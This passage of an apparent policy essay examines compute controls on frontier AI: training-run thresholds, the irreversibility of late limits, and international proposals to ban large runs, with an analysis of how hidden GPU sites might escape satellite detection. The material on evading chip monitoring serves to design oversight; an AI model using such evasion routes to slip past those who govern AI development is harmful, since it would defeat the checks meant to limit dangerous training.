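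Officials can often see growth in a developer's computing power in time to respond, because chips take months to order and install. But this growth is a poor guide to danger, since the developer may be buying chips to serve more customers rather than to train a larger model. Its existing stock of chips is a better guide. The 2022 review similarly looked at accumulated debt as well as new borrowing.

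A planned training run above a threshold is a more precise trigger. The main argument for it, from Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), is that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. The largest runs take months and extensive planning, so officials can know about them beforehand if the law requires developers to declare them. Belfield suggests requiring developers first to notify the government, then to assess the risks, and eventually perhaps to get official approval, as regulators already require for rocket launches.

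The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is, and it becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using broad tests of ability to correct for this. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a new model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP matches the abilities of older models trained with 10²⁵, officials could lower the threshold to 4 × 10²⁴. This would depend on developers honestly reporting how much compute they used.

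Of these triggers, a dangerous capability found in testing is the most direct sign of danger, but it comes latest. Testers also find only what they think to look for. When the US government acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, customers already had access to both. Once a dangerous model exists, officials have to control who runs it as well as limit training.

Test results are more useful for deciding about the next model. When a developer declares a training run above the threshold, reviewers could decide whether to allow it based on the abilities and weaknesses of the developer's last model. The IMF similarly judges whether a crisis is near by looking for an existing weakness together with a shock that could trigger the crisis. Reviewing the last model would still miss a sudden jump in ability from one model to the next.

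### Mistakes that can't be undone

If a government taxes foreign money and later decides that it was wrong, it can drop the tax and the money can return, though the country will have lost some investment in the meantime. A government that limits compute too late can't undo its mistake this way, because a model trained before the limit still exists.

This is a strong argument for acting early, but how strong depends on what officials learn during the delay. Suppose a six-month wait before a training run costs the developer and its customers $2 billion, and a dangerous model would do $500 billion of harm. If testing during the wait would catch and stop half of all dangerous projects, the wait is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 0.8 percent. If testing would catch only one in twenty, the chance has to be above 8 percent. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these quantities.

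Stopping useful work also does harm that can't be undone. A medical discovery that arrives six months late is too late for some patients. Officials should therefore prefer measures that do little harm when imposed by mistake, such as briefly delaying a single run or, if someone builds hardware that allows it, temporarily slowing the chips. A brief delay would do much less damage than banning a developer's purchases for years.

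Lifting a limit is also riskier with compute than with capital. Training methods may keep improving during a long halt, so AI capabilities could jump when it ends. Officials could reduce the jump by raising the limit in steps and testing the new models at each step, but they would need as much authority at the end of the halt as at the beginning.

### Proposals for an international limit

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in every participating country, including the United States and China. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be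 unrestricted. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about $2.1 million at the rental price used earlier, so the ban would cover many companies besides the leading developers.

Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s need about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and five years to perform 10²⁴. A small group could therefore carry out a run that needed approval undetected, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

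The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because better methods would loosen the limit. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify these drawbacks. Someone who considers the chance far smaller would find them hard to defend.

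Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and ask how small a facility would have to be for enforcement to fail. They treat monitoring known chips and tracking new ones as solvable, but finding hidden chips is much harder. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 1,000 has cooling much like a hospital's, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The estimate that detection weakens below about 10,000 H100s rests on a single public analysis, in which software that searched satellite images missed all four data centres below 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner trying to hide a site may be able to conceal a larger one.

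Four of the eight proposals set limits on training. Besides the two already described, these are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. The last column assumes chips running at 40 percent of their top speed:

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 3 days |
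| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | 29 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 years |

A hidden site just small enough that satellites might miss it could exceed the strictest limit in a weekend, but could hardly exceed the loosest. A low limit therefore depends on finding nearly every existing chip when the agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A higher limit is easier to enforce, but it allows much more capable models.

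The proposals also differ on who would decide. Scher and colleagues would begin with an executive council of the United States and China, which could add other powerful countries. They want it small so that it can change the rules quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the thresholds and that a national regulator or treaty body issue licences for chips. Belfield prefers an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Only countries whose regulation met the new agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

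Restrictions would end differently under each of these arrangements. Under Belfield's plan, a country would regain access by meeting the standards, whatever other countries did. With expiring licences, a halt would end when the regulator resumed renewing them. Scher and colleagues, like the IMF, tie the end of restrictions to conditions instead of a date. Scher and colleagues expect that meeting these conditions could take decades. The conditions might include a field of safety research with years of proven success, and broad agreement that its methods would work on systems smarter than people.

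A central bank can publish its reserves, and anyone can compare them with a target. But whether safety methods would work on a system that doesn't exist yet is a matter of opinion, and the two governments on the council would be rivals with a stake in the answer. So a workable agreement would need some intermediate conditions that outsiders could check, such as the results of agreed tests or a record of successful inspections.

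### Who judges now

On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He spoke at an AI safety summit in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. Such agreements could eventually supply the triggers for tightening or restoring access that compute controls lack, but they don't themselves limit compute.

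Participants at the same summit also wanted more access to compute, and proposed regional pools of chips to give countries in the Global South at least a basic amount. An international body that only restricted compute would have little to offer those countries, which is one reason Belfield's agency would promote access as well as inspect.

The United States and China have agreed on less. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they both saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither statement commits either government to limiting training. In the United States, the agreement leading American executives signed in September relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The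 Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

No international body assesses compute controls the way the IMF assesses capital measures. The UN has a scientific panel to give countries shared evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue where they can discuss it. But Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that countries still had to work towards independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

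The UN panel, or a similar group, might be able to take on a modest version of the IMF's role before any treaty. It could list each country's compute controls by their design, estimate what they cost other countries, and ask each government what would lead it to lift them. The IMF already encourages countries where large capital flows originate to consider how their policies affect other countries, without obliging them to adopt less effective policies. Governments could still refuse to answer on security grounds, and a new body would lack the IMF's established right to review its members' economies. Until some group does this, the Commerce Department will mostly judge its own controls.
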